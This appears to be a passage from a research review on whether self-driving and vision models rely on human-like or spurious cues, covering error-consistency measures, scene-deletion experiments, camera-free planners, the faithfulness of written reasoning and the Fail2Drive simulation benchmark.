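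Li and colleagues conclude that people and models still make different mistakes. They give the range of κ as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. The maximum is 1, but the average κ between two people was only 0.43 on an older set of pictures. Li and colleagues could not calculate that average for their own pictures because only one participant saw each photograph. Their data therefore do not show how much more people's mistakes differ from models' mistakes than from other people's.

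### How the comparison changes with difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, did have a human baseline. They used that older set, in which four people had judged each level of each distortion. They also wanted to compare different distortions fairly. A blur setting of 5 and a contrast setting of 5 have nothing in common except the number, so Xu and colleagues ordered the distortions by how much they hurt human accuracy:

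Δ = (mean score on distorted pictures − mean score on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures.

The score is the logit of a person's accuracy *a*, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out values near 100 per cent. On clear pictures the mean score was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Any kind of distortion that reduced accuracy to 60 per cent, a logit of 0.41, would therefore have a Δ of about −6.2.

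A statistical analysis divided the distortions into four groups, from hardly noticeable to so severe that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the most severe group because guesses don't show how an observer recognises things. They compared 31 models with people on the moderate and severe groups. Besides κ, they measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. If a person takes a blurred bicycle for a chair and a network takes it for a knife, κ counts that as agreement, but the stricter measure does not.

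Vision-language models made the most human-like errors across both groups. On moderate distortions, convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches, came closer to people than vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. On severe distortions the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' κ fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

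For a self-driving car, a comparison in light mist may therefore not predict one in dense fog. A developer who chose the network with the most human-like errors in mist could end up with the one that differs most from people in dense fog. The models also had different training data, so the experiment cannot show that a network's design causes the difference, and Xu and colleagues leave that question open.

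Part of the remaining gap comes from what people and networks receive as input. In the older experiments, people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly to take in much fine detail, while the networks received every pixel. Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures with low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes, before giving them to a network they had not retrained. The network's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, closing more than half of the gap to the human figure of 0.43. Its tendency to decide by shape rose from 60 to 96 per cent, the same as people's.

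Wolff and colleagues then used an algorithm to search for the filter that would make the network's errors most human-like. This filter also kept mainly the broad shapes, and it raised κ only slightly further, to 0.38. The researchers point out that the best blur roughly matches the sensitivity of human vision to fine detail in a 200-millisecond glimpse. But a driver can watch a cyclist for several seconds, and the match may not hold for a longer look. The blur also reduced the network's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. That would be a poor exchange for a car, since a developer wants the car to recognise the cyclist whether or not its errors resemble a driver's.

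### Whether accuracy brings models closer to people

The loss of accuracy was not a coincidence, because a network that gets everything right has no errors in common with people, so its κ is 0 even if it uses the same cues as they do. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest possible κ at each level of accuracy on the older pictures. This maximum is greatest, at 0.674, when the network gets 67 per cent right, and it falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

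The difference in accuracy is extreme for the light and dark checkerboard in LAION-C, where the best model got 97.2 per cent of the pictures right and the average person 53.1 per cent. They could therefore agree on at most 55.9 per cent of the pictures. Chance alone would give 52.9 per cent agreement, so κ could not exceed about 0.06. Across all six distortions, the accuracies were 67.5 and 47.0 per cent, which would allow a κ of up to 0.60. The difference in accuracy can therefore explain a very low κ on some distortions, but not, by itself, why the overall values stayed below 0.45.

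κ is also imprecise. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that with 400 pictures the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference that earlier work had reported between people and machines. They then recalculated the results of an influential comparison of 52 networks with people. People still agreed with each other more than the networks agreed with people. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the apparent differences between networks could be noise. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per observer, at a difficulty where observers get about 75 per cent right.

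In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) compared observers by correlating their decision variables rather than by whether their answers were right or wrong. In signal detection theory, the decision variable is the strength of the evidence for one answer over another. When an observer decides whether a picture shows a car or a boat, the evidence may point strongly to "car" or only slightly. Two observers who both answer correctly may still differ in which cars they find obvious and which doubtful, and κ ignores that difference.

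Qian and colleagues used recordings of 100 neurons from each of two macaque monkeys that had looked at 3,200 pictures in eight categories. For each pair of categories, they found the combination of neural signals that best separated the two, which gave every picture a position between, for example, "car" and "boat". They did the same with the internal signals of 43 networks and correlated the positions across monkeys and networks. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys but averaged only 0.29 between a network and the monkeys.

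The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the less it resembled the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70). Networks trained on much larger collections averaged 0.24, lower than the other networks. Earlier work with κ, by contrast, had found that larger training collections made networks' errors more human-like. Qian and colleagues reanalysed some of the human data behind that finding and suggest that the larger collections had brought the networks' accuracy closer to people's, which can raise κ even if the networks use the same cues as before.

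Qian and colleagues found a second distortion in how researchers had turned the networks' outputs into answers. Many networks learn a thousand narrow categories, and combining these into 16 broad ones made some networks favour certain answers. If two networks both choose "dog" too often, they will fail on the same pictures of cats, and κ will be high even if they respond to different features. When Qian and colleagues replaced the combining step with a classifier fitted to the task, the networks no longer looked so unusually alike.

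Decision-variable correlation also has weaknesses. It assumes that the brain combines its signals in the best possible linear way, and the result comes from two animals that only looked at the pictures and did not choose answers. Qian and colleagues advise caution in applying it to people. Still, both methods show a gap between networks and primates, and neither gives good reason to expect more accurate networks to use more human-like cues. A car maker that reports better object recognition has therefore not shown that its car recognises objects as a driver does.

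### Where people and models look

Researchers can also compare strategies by finding which parts of a picture matter to each observer. For a network, they use attribution methods, which produce a heat map of the regions that most influenced its answer. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that these maps helped people find a network's biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

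Fel considers two explanations. One is that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network relies on but not what it detects there. If the map is bright around a pedestrian's legs, the network may have detected the legs or the stripes of the crossing behind them. Fel therefore developed methods that extract the visual patterns a network uses and estimate how much each contributes to its answer. A more direct check is to hide the legs, or the stripes, from both people and the network and see whose answers change.

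The other explanation is that networks reason too differently from people for the maps to make sense to them. Fel trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to give the right answer. The networks adopted more human-like strategies, and their accuracy increased. This is compatible with the trade-off that Wolff and colleagues describe, which concerns shared errors, because a network can base its answers on the same parts of a picture as a person and still make fewer mistakes. Fel's result suggests that engineers could discourage an odd cue in a driving network without making it less accurate, although his experiments dealt with image recognition.

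### Questions about street scenes in Peru

Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Robusto-1 Dataset*, compared how people and vision-language models understand driving scenes. They recorded dashcam video in three Peruvian cities, where a car may meet three-wheeled taxis, street dogs and unpaved roads, all rare where self-driving cars now operate. In one scene the traffic light is red, but a police officer tells the driver to go. Developers hope that vision-language models will handle rare scenes like this one, so it matters whether the models understand them as people do.

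Nine people and six vision-language models answered 15 questions about each of seven five-second video clips. Five questions were about facts specific to the clip, such as the weather or the manoeuvre. Another five, including how many pedestrians were in the scene and whether the situation was hazardous for the driver, had a restricted choice of answers. The last five were hypothetical, such as what would have had to happen for the driver to crash.

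To compare answers in free text, Cusipuma and colleagues converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how similar each pair of answers from the same person or model was. With 35 answers to one type of question, this gives 595 pairs per respondent. Two respondents count as alike if the same pairs are similar for both. This method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience and does not require knowing which answers are correct.

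The models gave similar answers to each other on all three types of question. People agreed strongly on questions with restricted choices, less on factual ones, and hardly at all on hypothetical ones. A difference between a model and a person on a hypothetical question therefore means little, because another person would have differed too. If the models' unusual uniformity carried over to driving, a scene that misled one car might mislead every car with a similar model, while a hundred human drivers would probably respond in different ways.

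However, the models may have seemed more alike than they were because they phrase things alike, and numbers that represent a sentence's meaning can also reflect its style. People and models were fairly similar on questions with restricted choices, which leave less room for style. Seven clips are too few to show how models handle Peruvian traffic in general. The comparison also measured similarity, not correctness, so it would have counted as agreement if everyone had overlooked the police officer.

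### Different errors and dangerous errors

All of these experiments used only camera images, and all except Robusto-1 used still pictures. A car receives a stream of images, so a cyclist who is unclear in one frame may be obvious half a second later, and many cars also have lidar and radar. An unusual error on a single picture may therefore never affect the driving. A network could also match people on every still picture but misjudge how fast a cyclist is approaching, and the still-picture tests would not reveal this.

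κ also gives every error the same weight. If a network takes a lorry for a bus, the car will probably keep the same distance from it, but if it takes a child for a bollard, the car may not slow down. Two networks can have the same κ with people even if one makes only the first kind of error and the other only the second.

In a car with a human supervisor, it can be useful if the car's errors differ from the supervisor's. Suppose the car and the supervisor would each miss 10 of the same 100 hazards. If their errors are unrelated, they miss about one hazard in common. At a κ of 0.44 they miss five in common, and neither brakes for those. This assumes the supervisor is watching the road as closely as someone who is driving.

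Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors are easier to anticipate and therefore more acceptable, though they did not test this. The argument is somewhat convincing for people outside the car. A pedestrian who knows that drivers see badly in fog can wait at the kerb until a car has stopped, but she has no reason to wait in clear daylight for a car that fails to detect her because of the pattern on her coat.

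## Experiments that remove or alter parts of the scene

If a car fails to detect a pedestrian in clear daylight, an experimenter can test whether the pattern on her coat was to blame by giving her a plain coat, keeping everything else the same and running the model again. If the model now detects her, its earlier failure depended on the coat. A comparison with human errors could not show this. Models suit this kind of intervention because they can process the same moment many times, while a human driver meets it only once.

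The experimenter can change something that a human driver would ignore, such as the colour of a parked car, and check that the self-driving car's plan stays the same. The experimenter can also change something important, such as whether anyone is on the crossing, and check that the plan changes. Both checks are necessary because a car that never reacts to anything would pass the first, and a car that changes its plan at random would often pass the second.

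If a plan changes when it should not, the model relies on the altered cue, at least in the scenes tested. The test does not measure how often the cue misleads cars on the road, or whether another part of the system would prevent a crash. The alteration itself may also cause errors, because a picture with a blank rectangle resembles nothing in the training data. In physical tests, researchers have made image classifiers misread real road signs by putting stickers on them, although people could still read the signs easily. The classifiers must have used fragile cues, but the researchers designed the stickers to cause errors, so ordinary dirt may do much less harm.

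### Deleting road users from recorded traffic

Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, deleted road users from recordings of real traffic. They worked at Google Research and Waymo, and they tested models that forecast the path of a self-driving car up to eight seconds ahead from a detailed map and the recent movements of everyone nearby. They call a change to the scene non-causal if it would not alter what the car really does. If *X* describes the scene and *f*(*X*) is the car's true path, then a change Δ*X* is non-causal when

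*f*(*X* + Δ*X*) = *f*(*X*).

A robust model should give the same forecast before and after such a change.

The researchers asked people to watch 20-second recordings and mark every car, cyclist and pedestrian that influenced the self-driving car. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it, because deleting someone who did matter would spoil the test. People often disagreed, and about a quarter of the relevant road users were marked by only one person. On average, 13 per cent of the road users in a scene were relevant, and they were 28 metres from the car, compared with 49 metres for all road users. Cyclists were more likely to be relevant than vehicles or pedestrians.

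Each model proposes six possible paths. Its error is the average distance between the path the car really took and the closest of the six. Roelofs and colleagues measured how much this error changed in each scene, ignoring the direction of the change:

change = |error after deletion − error before deletion|.

Without the absolute value, a half-metre improvement in the forecast for one scene would cancel out a half-metre worsening in another. This would have hidden most of the effect, because removing the irrelevant road users improved the forecast in 43 per cent of scenes.

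In most scenes, removing the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.1 metres or less. But in some it changed by more than a metre, and by as much as 8 metres. In one of these scenes, the car turned right. At least one of the model's six paths included the right turn when all the road users were present, but none did after the irrelevant ones were removed. Averaged over all scenes, the change was between 25 and 38 per cent of the original error, depending on the model.

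The size of the effect also depended on whom they deleted. The table gives the average change across all models.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error (metres) |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| As many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |

When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant road users, deleting the relevant ones changed the forecasts almost three times as much, so the models could distinguish between the two groups to some extent. Deleting all the relevant road users changed the forecasts only slightly more than deleting all the irrelevant ones, but most scenes contain far more irrelevant ones. Surprisingly, deleting the relevant road users improved the forecast in 43 per cent of scenes, possibly because the car's recent movement already reflected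 its reaction to them, so the model could forecast the rest of the manoeuvre without information about its cause.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for the large changes. The models may have learned chance associations, for example between the car's path and the number of vehicles in a distant car park. Scenes with very few road users may have been rare in training. The models may also have inferred the road's position from the vehicles on it instead of from the map, since some forecasts broke the rules of the road layout once the vehicles were removed.

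Training a model with some stationary road users randomly removed reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres and also made its ordinary forecasts more accurate. More training data also reduced the sensitivity, though it would not reduce the habit of repeating the last action.

### Deleting one road user or many

The labellers judged road users one at a time, but the main test deleted dozens together. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object that a group can matter even if none of its members does. Suppose three delivery vans stand in a row beside a lane. The car would keep the same distance from the kerb if only one of them left, so a labeller might mark none of them. If all three left, the car could move over. A model would be right to change its forecast, but the test would count the change as a fault.

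Rahimi and colleagues also point out that the labels miss indirect effects. For example, an elderly pedestrian may cause someone else to step aside into the car's path, although the car never reacts to the elderly pedestrian directly. Roelofs and colleagues had told their labellers not to trace such chains, so in a queue of five cars they expected a label only for the car directly in front.

Nobody can rerun a real street scene with one person missing, so Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of 8 to 18 pedestrians who avoid each other according to fixed rules. They could then repeat each scene without a chosen pedestrian and measure the true effect on another pedestrian's path. That path often changed when more than two neighbours were removed together, even if removing each one alone had no effect.

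Rahimi and colleagues then tested six forecasting models by deleting one pedestrian at a time and comparing the change in the forecast with the true effect. The average discrepancy was between 0.02 and 0.05 for pedestrians with no real influence. It was between 0.33 and 0.72 for those with a direct influence, and almost the same for those with an indirect influence. The models mostly underestimated other people's influence. They conclude that the models' main weakness is reacting too little to road users who have an indirect influence through others, and that overreacting to irrelevant ones is a smaller problem.

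This conclusion comes from simulated crowds, not road traffic. A small discrepancy for irrelevant pedestrians is also weak evidence that a model works well, because a model that ignored everybody would get a perfect result on them. The objection does weaken the large changes in the earlier test as evidence of misleading cues, because some may have been correct responses to an emptier street. But it does not explain forecasts that ignored the road layout, since the map was still available and a car should follow its rules however many vehicles are missing.

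### Moving single objects in a simulator

A simulator allows smaller and more precise changes. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built PlanT 2.0, a planner for the CARLA simulator that receives an exact list of objects with their positions and speeds instead of camera images. The researchers could therefore edit the list directly and rule out poor perception as the cause of a bad plan. The planner had learned by imitating a rule-based expert. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, it had a driving score of 92.4, compared with 97.0 for the expert, so its failures were not due to generally poor planning.

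When roadworks blocked the car's lane, PlanT 2.0 planned a path around them. The researchers then moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, and then to the side of the road, but the planner still swerved as if they were in front of the car. When the researchers put the roadworks back and removed only the traffic cones, it planned to drive straight into the large warning sign. The planner had learned to associate cones with a particular swerve. This association worked in training because roadworks in CARLA nearly always look the same and stand in the car's lane.

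The system failed both kinds of check. It kept the same plan when the obstacle was moved out of the way, and it changed the plan when only the cones were removed. A human driver would steer around the sign with or without cones.

Another experiment showed that the planner used the car's angle in its lane as a cue. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic that made it unsafe to pass, and varied the angle slightly. When the car pointed straight ahead, the planner waited. When the car was rotated by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving, although the oncoming cars were still there. This happened in all four situations they tried. The expert had begun to turn only when the road was clear, so in the training data a turned car always meant a clear road. This is a form of causal confusion, because the clear road had caused the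 turn. Adding training examples with slightly rotated cars reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Speed limits had a similar effect. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, Gerstenecker and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h and changed nothing else. The planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They suggest that the planner used the speed limit to infer how fast the car was going, and so how much distance it needed to stop. They had left the car's speed out of the input because including it made the planner drive worse, which they attribute to causal confusion, and the planner evidently used the speed limit in its place.

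The planner also learned when the simulator's events would happen. In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the self-driving car. PlanT 2.0 slowed down before the parked car moved, apparently because it recognised the arrangement of parked vehicles, which occurs only in that scenario. But the simulator releases the parked car according to the self-driving car's speed, so braking early delayed the event. In training, the parked car had never pulled out late. When the researchers moved the self-driving car to within 6 metres of the parked car, the planner stopped slowing and planned to drive at 36 km/h, which would have caused a collision.

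Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that some of these faults may be specific to CARLA or to the expert. Real roadworks vary more than simulated ones, and a planner that uses cameras receives more detail than a list of boxes. Most of the examples show a single plan at a single moment. But the experiments connect each fault with a regularity in the training data, which a count of collisions could not do, and they suggest specific remedies. To correct the fault with the cones, the training data would need to include different kinds of roadworks in different places.

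### Taking the cameras away

The most drastic experiment removes all camera images. A planner that still scores well must be using other information. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) describes two such cases in open-loop tests on nuScenes. In 2023, a simple planner called AD-MLP achieved competitive scores without camera images, using the car's past path, a navigation command and its ego status, meaning its own speed, acceleration and steering state. A later planner, Ego-MLP, did the same without the past path. Much of nuScenes is straight, uneventful driving, so a planner can come close to the human path by continuing at its current speed.

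Newer tests are designed to prevent this. NAVSIM leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed. It also replaces the distance from the human path with a score out of 100 that combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, progress and comfort over a simulated four-second drive. A simple planner given only ego status scores 66.4, well below planners that use cameras.

Löwens and colleagues, who all work for Bosch, tested how much of a high score depends on the traffic in the scene. They replaced the current images used by DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with stored image data from up to ten earlier drives that passed within 20 metres of each test location. The stored data contains the road layout and perhaps how crowded the street usually is, but it cannot contain the cars and pedestrians that are there now. The planner still receives the car's current ego status.

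The table compares the three versions of the planner. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

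On the first version of NAVSIM, where human drivers score 94.8, the planner lost less than three points when it could not detect any of the traffic around it. Even the collision part of its score fell only from 99.0 to 98.3.

This was possible because the car's movement shows what the human driver had already begun to do. If the car is slowing down when the test starts, and the memories contain a pedestrian crossing just ahead, the planner can keep braking without detecting the person on the crossing. The test ends after four seconds. The planner also drove more cautiously than the version with cameras, and a car that covers less ground in four seconds meets fewer other road users.

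The advantage mostly disappeared in harder tests. In Bench2Drive, the car starts from a standstill, so its speed provides no clues, and it must drive whole routes in a closed loop. The version with memories completed 21 of the 220 routes without a fault. It completed all five routes on which a car joins a motorway ahead, because it had learned always to slow down before the slip road. In RealEngine, a simulator built from real scenes, researchers can insert vehicles that were absent from the original recording. With vehicles inserted, the planner with memories did worse than the one with neither memories nor cameras, although only 21 such tests were available.

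These results reveal more about the tests than about the camera-based planner, because a planner with cameras may react properly to traffic and gain almost no points for it on NAVSIM. DrivoR's higher scores in Bench2Drive and RealEngine suggest that its cameras gave it useful information about other road users. Löwens and colleagues also checked whether it had memorised the streets during training. When they retrained it without any recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it only there, its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

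A score of 93 points on NAVSIM does not show that a planner reacts to a pedestrian in front of it. Inserting or removing the pedestrian would test this more directly.

### Whether a model's stated reasons guide its driving

Vision-language models can write down a reason before they choose an action, for example that a pedestrian has stepped into the road and the car should stop. One such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), writes out a chain of causes and effects as it plans. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) cites it among several systems whose developers report that written reasoning improves driving.

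Better driving does not prove that the reasons caused it. A reason guides the car properly only if it depends on what is in the scene and the action depends on the reason. Oh and Lee tested this with dashcam videos of accidents and ordinary driving. They trained five openly available models to describe each scene and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. A second version of each model also learned counterfactual reasoning. Before choosing, it wrote and answered a question such as "What would have happened if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal?"

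In the main experiment, Oh and Lee covered parts of the video just before the collision and recorded how often the decision changed. The mask hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background. People changed their decision mainly when the mask hid the cause. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed in the models without counterfactual reasoning.

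| Model | Cause hidden | Irrelevant object hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 45.5 | 46.3 | 47.5 |
| InternVL2-2B | 40.8 | 36.7 | 38.5 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4 | 39.6 | 41.4 |

Hiding the cause had slightly more effect than the other masks in two of the five models, but made no consistent difference in the other three. Counterfactual reasoning did not make the models more selective. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, the three figures became 52.4, 54.6 and 51.9 per cent. Maps of the image regions that contributed to each word looked much the same with and without this reasoning, and did not clearly match the object that caused the accident.

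A model that changes almost half its decisions when a piece of background disappears is unreliable, whatever the explanation. But the masks may have caused many of the changes by making the video look unnatural, and random variation between answers may have caused others. Repeated runs on the unaltered video would reveal how much the answers vary by chance. Removing the hazard would also not be expected to change the decisions of a model that never detected it. The experiment therefore shows that the decisions did not depend specifically on the cause, but it cannot distinguish poor reasoning from poor perception.

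Counterfactual reasoning made the models more cautious. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's share of correct decisions from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent in videos where the model should have stopped, but lowered it from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent in videos where it should have kept going. In normal driving videos with no accident, the model wrongly chose to stop or slow down in 69 per cent of cases with counterfactual reasoning and 25 per cent without it. The difference remained after two kinds of reinforcement learning, when models with counterfactual reasoning made this mistake in 61 and 67 per cent of cases, compared with 12 and 22 per cent for those without it.

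A car that stops more often will avoid some accidents without understanding them, but it will also brake for no reason that other drivers can see. Oh and Lee tested whether alarming words caused the shift towards stopping by adding text to the normal videos. Text about hazards raised the rate of unnecessary braking from 69 to 72 per cent, but harmless text raised it to 79 per cent, so alarming words cannot fully explain the shift.

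The same caution might explain some of the reported improvements in driving. Oh and Lee used ordinary recorded traffic to compare planners trained with and without counterfactual reasoning. Where the human driver had moved sideways by at least 30 centimetres, the planner trained without the reasoning did so in 18 per cent of cases and the planner trained with it in only 6 per cent. Most recorded driving goes straight ahead, so a planner that rarely moves sideways can have a low average error and still fail to steer around an obstacle.

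All five models were small, with one to seven billion parameters, and Oh and Lee acknowledge that their findings may not apply to closed models or to specialised driving models such as Alpamayo-R1. Another vision-language model wrote most of the descriptions and the decisions treated as correct for the training and test videos, and people found serious errors in 14 of the 100 they checked. The main results were similar on the 86 that passed. The experiment shows why a higher driving score and a plausible explanation are not enough to support the claims for Alpamayo-R1, but given these limits it does not refute them. Oh and Lee also cite CausalDriveBench, a benchmark on which driving models' accuracy in answering questions about causes did not correlate with their accuracy in predicting paths. Masking the stated cause in Alpamayo-R1's input would test the claims more directly.

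### A planner's reasons on a real car

An explanation of a planner's decision is more trustworthy if the planner has to use it to reach that decision. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built at MIT and the self-driving company Motional and tested in a real car. The original planner, which learned from 80 hours of human driving, generates several possible paths, scores each on how human-like it is and follows the best one. The researchers replaced the scoring step with a network called CW-Net. It first estimates how well each path fits concepts such as "close to another vehicle", "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", then calculates the score from those estimates alone. In simulation, the car drove about as well as before.

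The tests took place on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver. At one point the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver assumed the pick-up area was the reason, but the estimate for "close to another vehicle" was high because of parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car away from the parked cars, the estimate fell and the car set off again.

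Elsewhere, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. CW-Net indicated a stopped vehicle ahead that was not there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with almost the same pattern of speed and concept estimates. This ruled out the cone but did not reveal what in the scene had made the planner respond as if a stopped vehicle were ahead. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can identify the concept behind a decision but cannot explain why that concept became active.

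The concept names can also mislead. On recorded scenes, CW-Net found 77 per cent of the cases in which a concept applied, but only 23 per cent of its detections were correct. An estimate labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may therefore respond to many other things, so the label describes the cue only approximately. The estimate is still more useful than a written reason in one respect, because it does affect the car's decision and a written reason may not.

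The explanations still helped people correct mistaken ideas about the car. In an online study, 120 participants followed the same events, some with CW-Net's explanations and some with generic ones. Those given CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver's original, wrong account (an average rating of 3.37, compared with 5.46 in the other group). An experienced driver in the car had twice guessed the wrong cause of a stop, so an observer's account of why a car braked is weak evidence of the cue it responded to.

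In the last test, the car approached a cyclist. It stopped safely every time, but the estimate for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this and began the later runs at lower speeds. The researchers later found in the data that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked the inputs needed to account for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and separate rule-based safety systems had stopped the car. Researchers testing the planner alone would have expected a collision, while someone watching from the pavement would have concluded that the car handled cyclists well.

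## How learned policies drive in unfamiliar simulated scenes

Most of the experiments on PlanT 2.0 examined a single plan, so they could not show whether the car would have corrected itself a second later. A closed-loop simulation can show this, and it lets researchers put a deer or a brick wall in the road without endangering anyone.

Benchmarks in the CARLA simulator usually contain the same kinds of events as the training data, with the same models of cars, cones and pedestrians. A policy can score well by memorising these, so a high score does not prove that it can handle new situations. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) therefore compared seven learned policies on familiar routes and on altered versions of the same routes.

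### Familiar and altered routes

Fail2Drive consists of 100 pairs of routes in a large CARLA town. The routes average 219 metres, short enough to make it obvious what triggered a failure. Both routes in a pair follow the same roads with the same traffic, which reacts to the car. The familiar route contains a standard CARLA event, or sometimes no event, and the altered route adds or changes one thing.

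Fail2Drive takes its driving score and success rate from Bench2Drive, the set of 220 simulated routes on which PlanT 2.0 had done well. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that does each once but finishes the route gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The success rate is the percentage of routes completed without any infraction. Fail2Drive then takes the harmonic mean of the driving score *D* and the success rate *S*, 2*DS* / (*D* + *S*), which is zero if the car never completes a route without an infraction.

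Gerstenecker and colleagues devised 17 kinds of change in four groups. The table gives the average change in the combined score for the four policies that drove well on the familiar routes.

| What the altered route requires | Example | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something irrelevant | Roadworks beside the car's lane | −4% |
| Braking for something that looks unfamiliar | An animal instead of a pedestrian | −7% |
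| Steering around something unfamiliar | A car parked at an odd angle | −34% |
| Behaving in a way rarely seen in training | Waiting at a fully blocked road | −54% |

All seven policies succeeded less often on the altered routes, with an average relative drop of 22.8 per cent.

| Policy | Input | Success, familiar (%) | Success, altered (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
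| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera, vision-language model | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact list of objects | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | Exact simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

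PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it receives the true position of every object, so poor perception cannot be the only cause. The expert's small drop shows that a car can complete the altered routes, but it is not evidence that hand-written rules generalise better, because the researchers had extended the expert's rules to cover the new events.

### Walls, pedestrians and missing cones

On one kind of altered route, a large wall blocks the road for 60 seconds, and the car should stop and wait. In four out of five cases, the wall shows a full-size photograph of a road. The four best policies scored about 100 on the same road without the wall and 0 with it. SimLingo planned a path along the photographed road and identified a vehicle in the picture.

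The photograph cannot explain all of these failures. PlanT 2.0 receives no images, and the lidar in TransFuser++ measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. The policies scored 0, so they also failed in the remaining case, where the wall had no road on it. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the road instead, the combined score of PlanT 2.0 fell by 69.5 per cent and that of TransFuser++ by 26.7 per cent. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed. The obstacles in training had always left a way past, so the policies had never needed to wait for one to move.

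The policies also had trouble with pedestrians walking along the lane ahead. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit a pedestrian in 87 per cent of runs. It often slowed down, but its written explanation mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. It had learned to follow vehicles and did not apply this properly to people on foot.

Small changes to roadworks cut two policies' scores to 0. TransFuser++ fell from 33 when the researchers removed the main warning sign, and PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 when they removed the cones but left the sign. The second result confirms in closed-loop driving that PlanT 2.0 depends on the cones. With unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, none of the four best policies scored above 23, even when the obstacles were large and clearly visible to both camera and lidar.

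Animals had a milder effect. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, although a human driver would brake for a pig too. HiP-AD tended to detect an animal as a pedestrian if its legs looked human, and placed the outline around the legs.

A policy can lose points without driving dangerously. Stickers or snow on stop signs raised SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions from 6 to 33 per cent, but the car still recognised the signs. CARLA recorded infractions because the car stopped too far before the line.

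The pairs also do not always isolate unfamiliarity. The wall, for example, is paired with an empty road, so the drop reflects both a new situation and a harder task. No human drivers took the test. A good photograph of a road might briefly deceive a person, though a row of hay bales would not. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer directly to real roads, but argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness there.

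### Steering to a point instead of following the lane

Many CARLA driving policies receive their route as target points, positions in the middle of the lane that are about 30 metres apart on average. The expert's path in the training data always passes through these points, so steering towards the next one usually matches the expert's steering. This is also much easier to learn than finding the lane in a camera image.

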